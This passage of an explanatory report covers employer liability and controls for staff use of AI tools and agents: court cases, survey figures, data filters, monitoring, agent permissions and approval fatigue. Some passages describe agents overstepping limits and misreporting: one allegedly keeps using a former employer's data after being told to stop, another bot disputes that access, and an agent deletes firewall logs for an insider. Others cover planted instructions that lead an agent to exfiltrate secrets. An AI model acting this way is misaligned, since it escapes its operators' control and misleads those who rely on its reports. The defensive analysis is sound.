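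Under the GDPR, a company does not have to pay compensation if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the harm. The court held that blaming a person who works under the company's authority does not prove this, because the company has to make sure that its staff follow its instructions. Otherwise almost any employer could avoid paying by showing that it had written rules. The lawyer still had to prove actual harm, since a breach of the regulation does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation.

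However, in a December 2023 case about a hacking attack on Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21), the same court held that national judges may not infer from the leak alone that the agency's security measures were inadequate. They have to examine the measures, and the agency has to prove that they were appropriate. An owner of a trade secret has a similar burden. But a customer's personal data stays protected even if the company was careless, and the carelessness only adds to what the company may owe.

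UK courts have considered whether an employer must pay for an employee's wrongdoing when the employer was not at fault. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the Morrisons supermarket chain, resented a disciplinary warning. Morrisons asked him to send payroll data to its outside auditors, and he kept a copy. In 2014 he put the details of almost 100,000 colleagues online. Thousands of them sued, and two lower courts held Morrisons liable. The Supreme Court reversed this in April 2020, in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, because Skelton had been pursuing a personal vendetta and publishing the data was not closely enough connected with his job.

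The judgment gives employers little reassurance about AI tools. The court also held that data protection law does not prevent an employer from being liable for a worker who breaks the law while doing the employer's business. An analyst who pastes customer emails into a chatbot to finish a report is such a worker. A British company may therefore have to pay for harm caused by well-meaning staff in circumstances where it would not have to pay for harm caused by a vengeful employee. US health regulations similarly make hospitals answerable for staff who act within the scope of their work.

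### Who answers for an agent

An employer cannot blame an AI agent the way juris tried to blame its staff, because courts do not treat software as a person who can bear responsibility. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Treating AI programs as tools protected the plaintiff's documents in *Warner*, but it works against a company when its tool does damage.

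The closest US ruling on AI agents and company secrets is *Capconvert v. Brown*. Capconvert, a search-marketing agency, accused its former employee Benjamin Brown of using its confidential information to build a competitor, Signyl. A federal court in California temporarily barred Brown from using the information, or any AI agent he had built, trained or prompted with it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), Brown told the agent to stop work and turn off its scheduled jobs, but it kept using Capconvert's data. Brown called this a leftover background process. In July 2026 the court wrote that the distinction between his own actions and the agent's "rings hollow", and found that he had violated the order.

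That ruling is narrow because Brown was already under a court order that explicitly named AI agents. It doesn't establish who is liable when an ordinary employee's agent makes a mistake. The case also shows how poor the evidence can be. *A bot maybe accessed a former employer’s trade secrets* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a document in the file, apparently an instruction to an agent, that reprimands it for breaking a rule against opening Capconvert's files. Another bot allegedly disputed that the agent had opened any.

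An employee's permission may not make an agent's access lawful. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent uses customers' Amazon accounts on their instructions. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports the court's preliminary finding that access may be illegal when a website forbids AI agents, even if the account holder agreed to it. Perplexity had appealed by March. McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, calls the opinion "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the federal computer-crime law after *Van Buren*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that narrowed it. If the ruling stands, an analyst who lets an agent log in to a customer's ordering portal could create a legal problem with the customer, even with a valid password.

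AI agents can also commit a company to a deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A purchasing agent that accepts a bad price may therefore bind the employer to it.

### Questions without a ruling

No published decision appears to settle whether an employee's forbidden paste costs the employer a trade secret, or whether an enterprise licence is a reasonable measure by itself. Other questions are just as open:

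- **Secrets that AI can reconstruct.** Information that others can readily work out by proper means is not a trade secret. IPWatchdog noted in April 2026 that no reported decision had dealt with information that an AI tool can piece together from public sources. Some commentators fear that most secrets would lose protection. Others think that information so easy to rebuild never deserved it.
- **Warning the provider.** Section 1839 covers a person who learns that it received a trade secret by accident or mistake and then discloses or uses it, provided the person has not yet materially changed its position. An employer that promptly tells an AI provider about an accidental paste might therefore be able to restrict what the provider does next. It is unclear whether training a model on the text would count as a change of position.
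- **Planted instructions.** An outsider who tricks an agent into sending out a secret has probably used improper means, since section 1839 includes misrepresentation. The harder question is whether the owner was careless to give the agent outside mail, private files and a way to send data all at once. The judges in *du Pont* excused owners for attacks they could not foresee, but researchers have published attacks of this kind since 2023. Ropes & Gray cites one pending test of a related issue, *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, about the hidden instructions of an AI product that a competitor allegedly extracted by prompt injection.
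- **Agents that exceed their instructions.** If an agent leaks a secret that nobody asked it to open, the loss could fall on the employer, the employee who connected it, the software's maker or the model's provider. Nealon, in *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, wrote that court guidance on liability for such incidents was uncertain, and advised companies to examine what their agents have permission to do.

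## Policies, approved tools and data filters

A company that has to show a court it took reasonable care will usually point to its AI policy, the tools it gives staff, the sites it blocks, its data filters, its training and its monitoring. Several surveys count the firms that have these controls, but hardly anyone has measured whether leaks fell after a firm introduced one. Most of the evidence on whether they work therefore comes from comparing different companies or from vendors of the controls.

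### Written policy

An AI policy specifies which tools and accounts employees may use and which data they may enter. It helps people who would follow the rules if they knew them, and it gives managers rules to enforce, but it can't stop anyone from pasting a contract into a chatbot.

The best figure on the adoption of AI security practices comes from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has no product to sell. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted by Ipsos, covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans. About 7% of all British businesses therefore reported having such practices.

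The question was about practices or processes, so the 24% is not the share of firms with a written AI policy. The figure may also miss much AI use, because 45% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. An owner could say this without knowing that the bookkeeper uses ChatGPT every day.

Security staff, who tend to work at larger firms, report higher rates. O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and training, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. Nearly three in four organisations had rules for AI use, but fewer than half of the respondents called those rules comprehensive, according to Markovic's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). Two security software vendors give lower figures. Tines' *Voice Of Security 2026 Report* (2026) puts the share with formal, active policies at half, and Darktrace puts it at 37%, down from 45%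 in its earlier survey. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 36% had a formal AI risk programme, according to *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), a summary by the sponsor, Backslash Security.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a yes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Security practices to manage AI risks | 24% |
| Backslash Security, for SANS | 536 security and IT practitioners | A formal AI risk programme | 36% |
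| Darktrace | Survey participants in several countries | A formal policy on safe AI use | 37% |
| Tines | Security staff | Formal, active AI policies | 50% |
| O'Reilly, in Markovic | 209 security professionals | Any rules for AI use | Nearly 75% |

The answer also depends on seniority. SANS (2026) found that half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal programme, while practitioners disagreed. Only 57 senior leaders answered that part of the survey, so half is fewer than 30 people. Still, the disagreement matters more than the percentages, because a programme that staff cannot see is "not governing much in practice" (SANS, quoted in the Journal of Accountancy).

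The O'Reilly survey has the most useful comparison between firms with and without a policy. At firms with a comprehensive policy, 17% of respondents described the use of sensitive data in unapproved AI tools as widespread. At firms with a basic policy, 35% did, about the same as at firms with no policy. Taken at face value, only a comprehensive policy reduces the problem, by about half.

That reading is plausible but rests on a small sample. If 90 respondents had a comprehensive policy and 60 a basic one, the percentages represent about 15 and 21 people. Each respondent judged both the policy and the behaviour, and a security manager who wrote the policy may rate both generously. Firms that write detailed rules probably also buy better tools and train more people. The comparison has one advantage over the Melbourne survey's figures on broken rules, because people can put sensitive data into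 a chatbot whether or not their employer has a policy.

### Approved enterprise tools

An approved tool gives employees a permitted way to do what they would otherwise do on a personal account. The employer gets a contract with the vendor, control over sign-in and usually some records of use. The tool also reduces the temptation to break the rules, which a policy alone does not.

Many firms still have no approved AI tool. DSIT found that 21% of British businesses, and 45% of large ones, had adopted any AI tool, which would include a chatbot on the company website. *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, by DNV, a risk-management company that sells security services, cites a 2025 MIT study. The study found that 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% reported regularly using personal AI tools for work.

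DNV reports that 40% of companies had an AI subscription and over 90% had staff using personal AI tools, and concludes that bans have not stopped adoption. But most companies without a subscription may not have banned AI and may just not have bought one yet. The figures also imply that at least 30% of companies had both a subscription and staff using personal tools, which shows a limit of DNV's own remedy.

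DNV also reports a December 2025 British survey of family doctors by the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity. It found that 28% used AI in clinical practice, including 11% who used only public tools and 4% who used both public and enterprise tools. More than half of the doctors who used AI therefore used public tools at least some of the time, and doctors' notes can contain diagnoses.

Violations per prompt fell at Netskope's customers during a year in which company-managed accounts became more common. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. These accounts probably caused some of the fall, but it has other possible causes, so it does not measure their effect.

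Other claims for approved tools have less evidence behind them. Nasstar's *Shadow AI triples in a year* says the organisations avoiding leaks are those that offer a secure alternative instead of a ban. Nasstar sells Microsoft's software, and the article gives no data for the claim. It also cites a Microsoft-commissioned survey of more than 2,000 British employees, 71% of whom had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. That figure is evidence that unapproved use is common, but not that buying Microsoft's Copilot reduces leaks.

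Approved tools lose users when they are worse than public ones. DNV acknowledges that corporate services can lag behind consumer versions and advises making the approved tool easier to access than the alternatives.

Some security staff also distrust the contracts. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly doubts that providers will keep their promise not to train on business data, noting that some AI companies have bought failing start-ups to get training data. Those purchases show how much the companies want data, but they don't show that any provider has broken its contract. A provider caught breaking the promise would risk losing its most valuable customers, so the promise probably protects data much better than the default terms of a consumer account.

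### Blocking, and a model of prohibition

Employers can forbid a tool in writing, block it technically, or do both. They usually block tools with a web gateway, which checks each site an employee tries to open against a list and refuses the connection if the site is barred. DNV writes that about one in four organisations first responded to generative AI with a ban. In the Melbourne survey, 6% of employees reported a ban.

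A gateway works only on devices and networks that the company manages. DSIT found that 66% of British businesses allow access only from devices they own, so employees at the other third may be able to open company files on a home laptop where no block applies. Even under strict device rules, employees have their own phones, so the early block at one Australian infrastructure operator is weak evidence of its staff's habits.

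Employees who lose one tool may also switch to another. According to Quinn's *Shadow AI Tied to $19.5M Insider Risk Explosion*, employers in the Ponemon study that DTEX sponsored reported that users moved to Gemini, Perplexity or AI browsers when ChatGPT was restricted. DTEX sells software that would detect such a move, and the account does not give the share of users who moved or the share who stopped. Some surely did stop, because a block adds effort and an employee with a mild interest in a chatbot may not look for another.

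The most quoted evidence against bans is a calculation in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*. Bello and Hastings (2026) modelled five levels of control over employees' personal AI accounts and concluded that a ban leaves risk close to the baseline. Canale and Soulis (2026) cite this result in *Detecting Shadow AI* to support the claim that a ban alone does not solve the problem.

The model works as follows. It lists seven kinds of technical control, including DLP, web gateways and access management, and counts how many a company has. It assumes that official guidance on AI risk covers most of the relevant risks on paper, but that only a quarter of that coverage holds when employees use their own accounts. This leaves a starting gap of about 0.77, where 1 means the company can enforce nothing. Each added control then closes part of the gap:

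gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in place)

| Level | What the company has | Technical controls | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | A written ban | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | Informal guidance and a scan for sensitive data | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | An approved tool, training, DLP and a web gateway | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | Also cloud-access controls, checks on software settings and access management | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
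| 5. Optimised | Also control of cloud permissions, with continuous monitoring | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

Prohibition comes out worst because Bello and Hastings define it as a ban with no technical controls. The first level is the baseline, so the result would be the same whatever employees did. They varied the one-quarter figure from 0.15 to 0.40 and the direction of the result never changed, but they acknowledge that the model's structure guarantees this.

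Bello and Hastings call their model directional, not empirical, and say that they chose its parameters. They gave training and accountability no numerical value because any number would have implied a precision they could not support. The approved tool at level 3 therefore adds nothing to the score.

Companies usually enforce a ban with a gateway that blocks the main AI sites, and this combination falls between the levels. The formula gives it a gap of 0.67 because it treats all seven controls as equally useful. In practice, a gateway might stop most casual use or almost none. The model cannot determine which, so a company would have to measure it.

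In May 2026 CB Financial Services, a community bank group, told US regulators that an employee had put customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers into an unapproved AI application. According to Bello and Hastings, the employee used a personal account on a personal device. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. The site block would not have reached a personal device, though the access limits could have helped if they had kept the customer list off it.

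### Data filters and their limits

Blocking a site applies to every use of it, while DLP software checks what the employee is sending and can warn them instead of blocking it. Warnings are a reasonable compromise for text that might be harmless. An analyst who sees "this looks like customer data" may remove the names and carry on, or may click through because they have seen the same message ten times that week.

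The government survey did not cover DLP. In response to its closest question, 51% of British businesses said they had rules for storing and moving personal data securely, but they may not enforce those rules.

There is little evidence that DLP reduces leaks. Vendors publish how often their filters act, but an employee whose upload is blocked may send the same text from a phone. A company could learn more by turning on warnings in half its departments for three months and comparing uploads between the two halves, though it would still miss uploads from phones.

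The filters miss several kinds of data altogether:

- **Personal phones.** An employee can read a price formula off the screen and type it into a chatbot on a phone. DNV notes that a screenshot from a personal device is enough to leak confidential information.
- **Retyped or paraphrased text.** Rules work best on fixed patterns such as card numbers and document labels. "We can go 12% below list for the northern customer until March" contains neither, but a competitor would love to read it. According to Netskope (2026), which would like to sell firms something better, only 8% of organisations have controls that judge the meaning of a text.
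- **Images.** A screenshot of a spreadsheet contains no text until software recognises the characters in it, and small print or a handwritten diagram can defeat that step.
- **Encrypted apps.** AI apps encrypt their connections, so the company has to inspect the text in the browser or on the device, or decrypt the traffic at its own gateway. Some apps refuse to connect through such a gateway. The company then has to block the app or exempt it.

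Filters may also fail to detect which account the text is going to. Netskope reports that 88% of organisations cannot distinguish personal AI accounts from corporate ones. At such a company, a rule that allows customer data in the approved ChatGPT workspace would also allow it in an employee's personal account.

False alarms limit how strict the rules can be. In a hypothetical firm, staff send 10,000 prompts a day and 100 of them contain something confidential. A filter catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the other 9,900.

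- Correct alerts: 80
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- Share of alerts that are false: 198 ÷ 278 ≈ 71%

Reviewing the alerts at four minutes each would take more than 18 hours a day, which is the work of two or three people. The firm can loosen the rules and miss more real cases, or stop reading most alerts. Leaving alerts unread is tempting because nobody has to announce it, but it creates a damaging record, and a court may later ask why the firm ignored a warning from its own software.

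Data filters also don't prevent harm caused by an AI assistant's output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge imposed sanctions. This could have happened without any confidential text leaving the law firm. Only a person checking the citations would have caught the error. In the O'Reilly survey, 49% of security staff worried about colleagues trusting unchecked AI output, the same share that worried about leaks through commercial AI tools.

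### Training

Training can teach employees why a personal account differs from a work account and which data they may not paste. DNV points out that even well-meaning staff may not be able to tell what is proprietary. A short session with examples from their own department could help.

DSIT found that 19% of British businesses had given staff any cyber security training in the past year, including 14% of the smallest firms and 84% of large ones. Much of this training was probably about phishing emails, so the share of businesses that taught staff anything about AI must be lower.

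In the Melbourne survey, careless use was more common among people with AI training. This is weak evidence against teaching staff what data to keep out of AI tools, because training in how to use AI is different and enthusiastic users are more likely to sign up for it. No before-and-after study of AI data training at work appears to exist, so advice to train staff rests mainly on common sense.

Training probably helps employees who believe their chats are private, but not those who know the rule and break it to meet a deadline. Most of PagerDuty's respondents were in the second group, and a better approved tool would probably achieve more with them than another course.

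### Monitoring staff

Companies monitor and record employees' activity so that they can find rule-breaking or reconstruct an incident. DSIT reports that 33% of British businesses monitor user activity, though the summary of its survey gives 30%. Neither figure shows whether these businesses can see AI use.

Surveys give conflicting results on whether organisations can see their own AI use. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) covers a survey of more than 650 security leaders, run with ArmorCode, which sells security software. In it, 90% said their organisation could see its AI use, yet 59% confirmed or suspected shadow AI, so at least 49% must have given both answers. In the SANS survey of practitioners, 63% said they could not see where AI was running or what it could reach. The practitioners are more believable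 here because they would have to do the monitoring.

Network monitoring is not enough to find AI use, especially when the AI is an agent running on a laptop. Canale and Soulis explain that monitoring shows an encrypted connection, sometimes to an address shared by unrelated services, but not which program opened it. It also misses laptops outside the office and models that run entirely on the device.

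A free Windows program checks which programs on an employee's laptop contact AI services, without reading any content, and shows the employee a notice to acknowledge. In a test on one computer with 12 simulated agents and 9 harmless workloads, it detected every agent in most runs. Two simpler rules that judged programs only by their behaviour also flagged every harmless program built to act like an agent. The test was small, and the program detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. The approach is still useful because employees learn about the monitoring from the notice, and the company learns from their acknowledgement that they know the rule.

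**Legal limits.** In Europe, records of what an identifiable employee does on a computer are personal data under the GDPR. The employer needs a lawful reason to collect them, must inform staff and may collect only what its purpose requires. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer who was dismissed after his employer read his private messages on a work account. The employer had forbidden personal use, but the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether it had warned him how far the monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A rule against personal chatbot use therefore does not by itself entitle a European employer to read every prompt.

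US federal law gives employers more freedom to monitor their own systems, but some states require notice. New York has required written notice of email and internet monitoring since 2022.

Employers face similar practical limits everywhere. They can't open a personal account or inspect a private phone without the employee's agreement, and heavier monitoring of office computers may push more AI use onto personal accounts and phones. Monitoring also collects personal information the employer would be better off not having, because people ask chatbots about their health, debts and managers.

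### Meta's tracking programme

Meta's Model Capability Initiative became a warning about such collections in 2026. Meta announced the program to staff in April. It recorded how US employees worked in order to teach AI models ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from a menu, and was not meant to catch insiders. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the program captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots.

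Employees at first had no way to opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, partly because they feared it would record passwords, immigration documents and card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Employees therefore had to predict when something sensitive would appear on the screen.

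On 18 June, Meta learned that the collected data was open to its whole workforce. Outlook Business, relaying Reuters, reports that a first patch failed to secure it. Meta paused the programme on 22 June. According to HR Brew, the exposed material included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions, and reportedly one employee's tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Under the definitions in Verizon's report, this was therefore an incident but not a confirmed breach.

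Reuters also reported in June, according to Income Magazine's *Un instrument al Meta pentru monitorizarea angajaţilor intră în conflict cu regulile*, that the collection was broader than Meta had first said and risked a conflict with European data protection authorities. The programme covered only staff in the United States, but their screens can show messages from colleagues in Dublin. The programme was still suspended in September. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned, but had not explained how it had used the data.

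Security monitoring that records screens or keystrokes also creates a store of sensitive data. If the software takes a screenshot while an analyst has a salary sheet open, the company now has a second copy that the original file's access rules do not protect. Even a DLP alert can hold the card number that triggered it. An employer can reduce this risk by recording that a rule matched, on which account and when, without keeping the text. Investigators would then know less about each case, so the employer has to weigh that loss against the risk of storing more sensitive data.

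## Limits, approvals and logs for AI agents

Employers monitor staff mostly to find out what has already happened. They can also limit an AI agent in advance, because it can use only the access that somebody gives it. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agent that prepared the analyst's customer report would not meet this standard, since it could read a whole mailbox and send messages outside the company. Many firms will use such agents anyway, and most of the agencies' advice is about doing so with less risk.

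### Finding the agents

An employer can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. The agencies advise keeping a registry of approved agents and their roles, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. Company systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry.

Probably few companies have a complete list, since most practitioners in the SANS survey could not see where AI was running. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server installed. The same vendor reports that security departments know of about a third of their organisation's AI use. The first figure covers developers, who use more AI tools than most employees, and the second comes from customers who bought a product for finding such tools, so neither describes an ordinary office.

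A list of installed software also misses some agents, because an agent can be a script of a few dozen lines that an analyst wrote in an afternoon, with no installer or product name.

### How unapproved tools could multiply

Canale and Soulis argue that agents will make this gap grow faster. Employees once had to find and adopt each unapproved tool, but an agent can build a new one with almost no effort, using the employee's access rights. Some of the scripts and automations it leaves behind also call a language model, so they could create more tools without human involvement.

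Their model follows the number of unapproved tools from month to month. In slightly simplified notation:

tools next month = tools now × (1 − d + r) + n

Here n is the number of new tools that employees create with their agents, d is the share of existing tools that the firm removes or people abandon each month, and r is the average number of new tools that an existing tool creates by itself. If r is larger than d, the total number of tools grows exponentially.

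Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each create one tool every two months, so n is 50. It already has 1,000 unapproved tools. One in five of these can create others, and each of those 200 makes one every two months. That adds 100 tools a month, so r is 0.10. What happens next depends on how many tools the firm retires:

- At 5% a month: 1,000 + 50 + 100 − 50 = 1,100
- At 15% a month: 1,000 + 50 + 100 − 150 = 1,000

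| Month | Tools if 5% disappear each month | Tools if 15% disappear each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 2,592 | 1,000 |
| 24 | 5,450 | 1,000 |

Canale and Soulis use these rates to illustrate the model. Tripling the retirement rate stops the growth but leaves the firm with ten unapproved tools per employee, ten times the level the model gives for shadow IT without agents.

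Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their model is an argument, not a measurement. Its equation produces exponential growth, but a real firm would run into limits such as computing budgets and employees' attention. Nobody has measured how often automated tools create other tools, and they do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. The model also counts all tools equally, although a script that renames files matters much less than one that reads a mailbox.

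A firm can offer good approved tools, which reduce the number of employees who turn to unapproved agents. It can narrow agents' permissions and the list of connectors they may use, which makes it harder for them to create new tools. It can also retire more tools, but only those it has found.

### Testing a detector against look-alikes

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free Windows program, to find unapproved agents. It is designed to scan each laptop once an hour, and it shows employees a notice when it detects one. Canale and Soulis tested whether a scanner could recognise an agent by its behaviour alone.

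An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so does a lot of ordinary software, including the standard tool for installing JavaScript packages. For three of their simulated agents, Canale and Soulis built a "behavioural twin", a program that runs the same script but connects to a harmless service, such as a public library of software packages. A rule based only on behaviour has to treat an agent and its twin alike.

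The test had three groups of programs:

- **12 synthetic agents.** Most contacted a real AI service with an invalid key, so no data went out, and ran harmless commands.
- **3 AI components.** These were AI software but not agents, such as an MCP server running by itself.
- **9 harmless workloads.** Three were twins, five were ordinary programming tasks and one was a program with a setting that could make it look like an agent.

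Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one workstation and counted a program as detected if the scanner caught it in most runs. They compared Agent Detector with two behaviour-only rules. One flagged any program that had both a secure outside connection and a command shell, and the other flagged only script-running programs that had both.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
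|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rule, script-running programs | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule, any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and the package installer. Agent Detector did better because it also identifies the service a program connects to.

The perfect score makes the program look more reliable than it is. It caught two of the agents in only three of five runs, and it caught 11 of the 12 when the test was repeated with administrator rights. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed on some of these same programs. The test included only nine harmless workloads, and even if they were a random sample, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in three.

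The detector's main weakness is that it can miss an agent depending on when it scans. Canale and Soulis ran scans at 40 random moments for an agent that connected only now and then, and 15 of them (38%) detected it. For some AI providers, the detector depends on a record of recently used web addresses that Windows keeps for only a few minutes. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that opened its connection long before the scan.

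If each hourly scan independently had a 38% chance of detecting such an agent, eight scans would catch one that ran for the whole working day about 98% of the time. Scans would catch one that ran for only ten minutes about 6% of the time, because a scan would have to fall within those ten minutes and then detect it. Commercial agents are easier to find because they leave installed files and settings behind.

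The program also found the real AI tools on the workstation, including two background services that run whether or not anyone uses them. Finding a running agent therefore does not show that an employee is using it. Canale and Soulis suggest a field study in a real company as the next step, to measure how common unapproved agents are and how often the program raises false alarms.

### Giving each agent its own identity

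Once the company knows about an agent, it has to decide how the agent logs in. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, people commonly share their work credentials with their agents, so the company's systems can't distinguish the agent from the person. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The mail server can then record that an analyst's agent sent a message on the analyst's behalf.

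Anyone who copies a long-lived key can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. A safer type of token works only for a program that proves, with each request, that it also holds a matching secret key, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

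Giving an agent a separate identity can also let insiders do things their own permissions forbid. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow that, although the insider's do not. To prevent this, the system has to check the rights of both the agent and the person giving the instruction, and allow only what both may do.

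Standards for these controls are still developing. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper NIST published in February. A second post in NIST's series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. NIST plans a practice guide with tested examples, but its project page still had a request for comments in November. Companies can already use OAuth and other established standards, though they have to work out many of the details themselves.

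### Permissions that fit the task and expire

Under least privilege, the agent preparing the customer report can read that one customer's orders and complaints and save a draft. It cannot send mail or open other customers' contracts, and its access ends once the draft is ready.

A time limit can greatly reduce how long an agent has access. If the report takes half an hour each quarter, the agent needs access for two hours a year. A connection that the analyst never closes is open for 8,760 hours a year, more than 4,000 times as long. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is done, and temporary extra rights for sensitive steps.

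The agencies also advise checking an agent's permissions on every request. If systems check only when the agent starts, it can keep using rights that the company has since withdrawn. The agencies also advise never letting an agent change its own permissions.

A company can only grant the permissions that a service offers. If the mail service has a single permission for reading all mail, the analyst can't limit the agent to one customer's messages. NIST points to an extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request more specific permissions. Where a service doesn't support it, the company could copy the relevant emails into a folder and connect the agent to that folder instead.

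A harder problem is that nobody knows in advance everything an agent will need. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources. The second question arises, for example, when an agent works out a salary from files that an employee is allowed to open.

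### Approved connectors and isolated workspaces

Connectors determine what an agent can do with its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate advises limiting agents to a list of approved tools and versions and rechecking them regularly. The version matters because an MCP server can gain new abilities after the employee approves it. Attackers may also publish harmful tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. Agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so the agencies recommend plain descriptions in a standard format.

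These checks matter more as connectors can do more. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than only read data, rose from 27% to 65%.

A company can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that gives it access only to chosen files and services. NIST suggests this for agents on employees' own computers, where agents otherwise run with the user's full rights. A coding agent in a sandbox can delete its copy of a project without affecting the original. The agencies add that agents should not be able to write to the logs that record their actions.

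Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also protects only what is outside it and not connected to it. If the analyst connects a sandboxed agent to the company mailbox, the agent can still delete the mail, because the messages are on the mail server. A scanner on the laptop may not detect agents inside the sandbox, so the company has to record them in its registry when it sets them up.

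### Why people approve almost everything

A person is often the last check before an AI agent acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the coding agent originally asked for approval before every file change and command. The employee who wanted the work done therefore had to answer a long series of approval requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, which has little to do with safety.

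Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 62% of users had used a mode without permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Employees who get frequent approval requests start approving them out of habit, because careful reading so rarely changes the answer. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, each takes 15 seconds to read properly, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. An employee who reads them all spends 25 minutes a day on it and finds something to refuse about once every two working weeks. Clicking "yes" without reading gives the same result nearly every day. NIST compares this to a known attack on logins, in which a criminal sends so many sign-in requests to someone's phone that the person eventually approves one.

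Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous approval requests by giving coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers who did not know what the study was measuring. Each session included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the request early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

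The overall rate may be low partly because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline within a session is better evidence of habit, since the stakes were equally low throughout.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second AI check to review each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

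These results support a product that Anthropic sells, and the comparison does not include how many safe commands the check blocked. A filter that blocks too much would also catch most dangerous commands, but users would soon turn it off. The check let through about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans. Employers that rely on staff to approve each action should therefore check their settings. Administrators can set a different default for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

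The better use of human approval is to ask rarely, and only about the few actions that carry most of the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to sort actions by likely harm and by how easily someone can undo them, and to leave that decision to the people who design or run the system, not to the agent. For the customer report, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Sensible control |
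|---|---|---|
| Search this customer's orders | Nothing changes | No request, but a log entry |
| Save a draft report | Yes | No request |
| Send the report outside the company | No | The analyst reads the report and checks the address |
| Delete customer records | Only from a backup | A second person approves |

Approval by a second person matters for insider risk because an analyst's own approval can catch the agent's mistakes but does nothing to stop an analyst who wants to steal or destroy data. Companies have long required two people to approve large payments for the same reason.

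### Logs that separate the agent from the person

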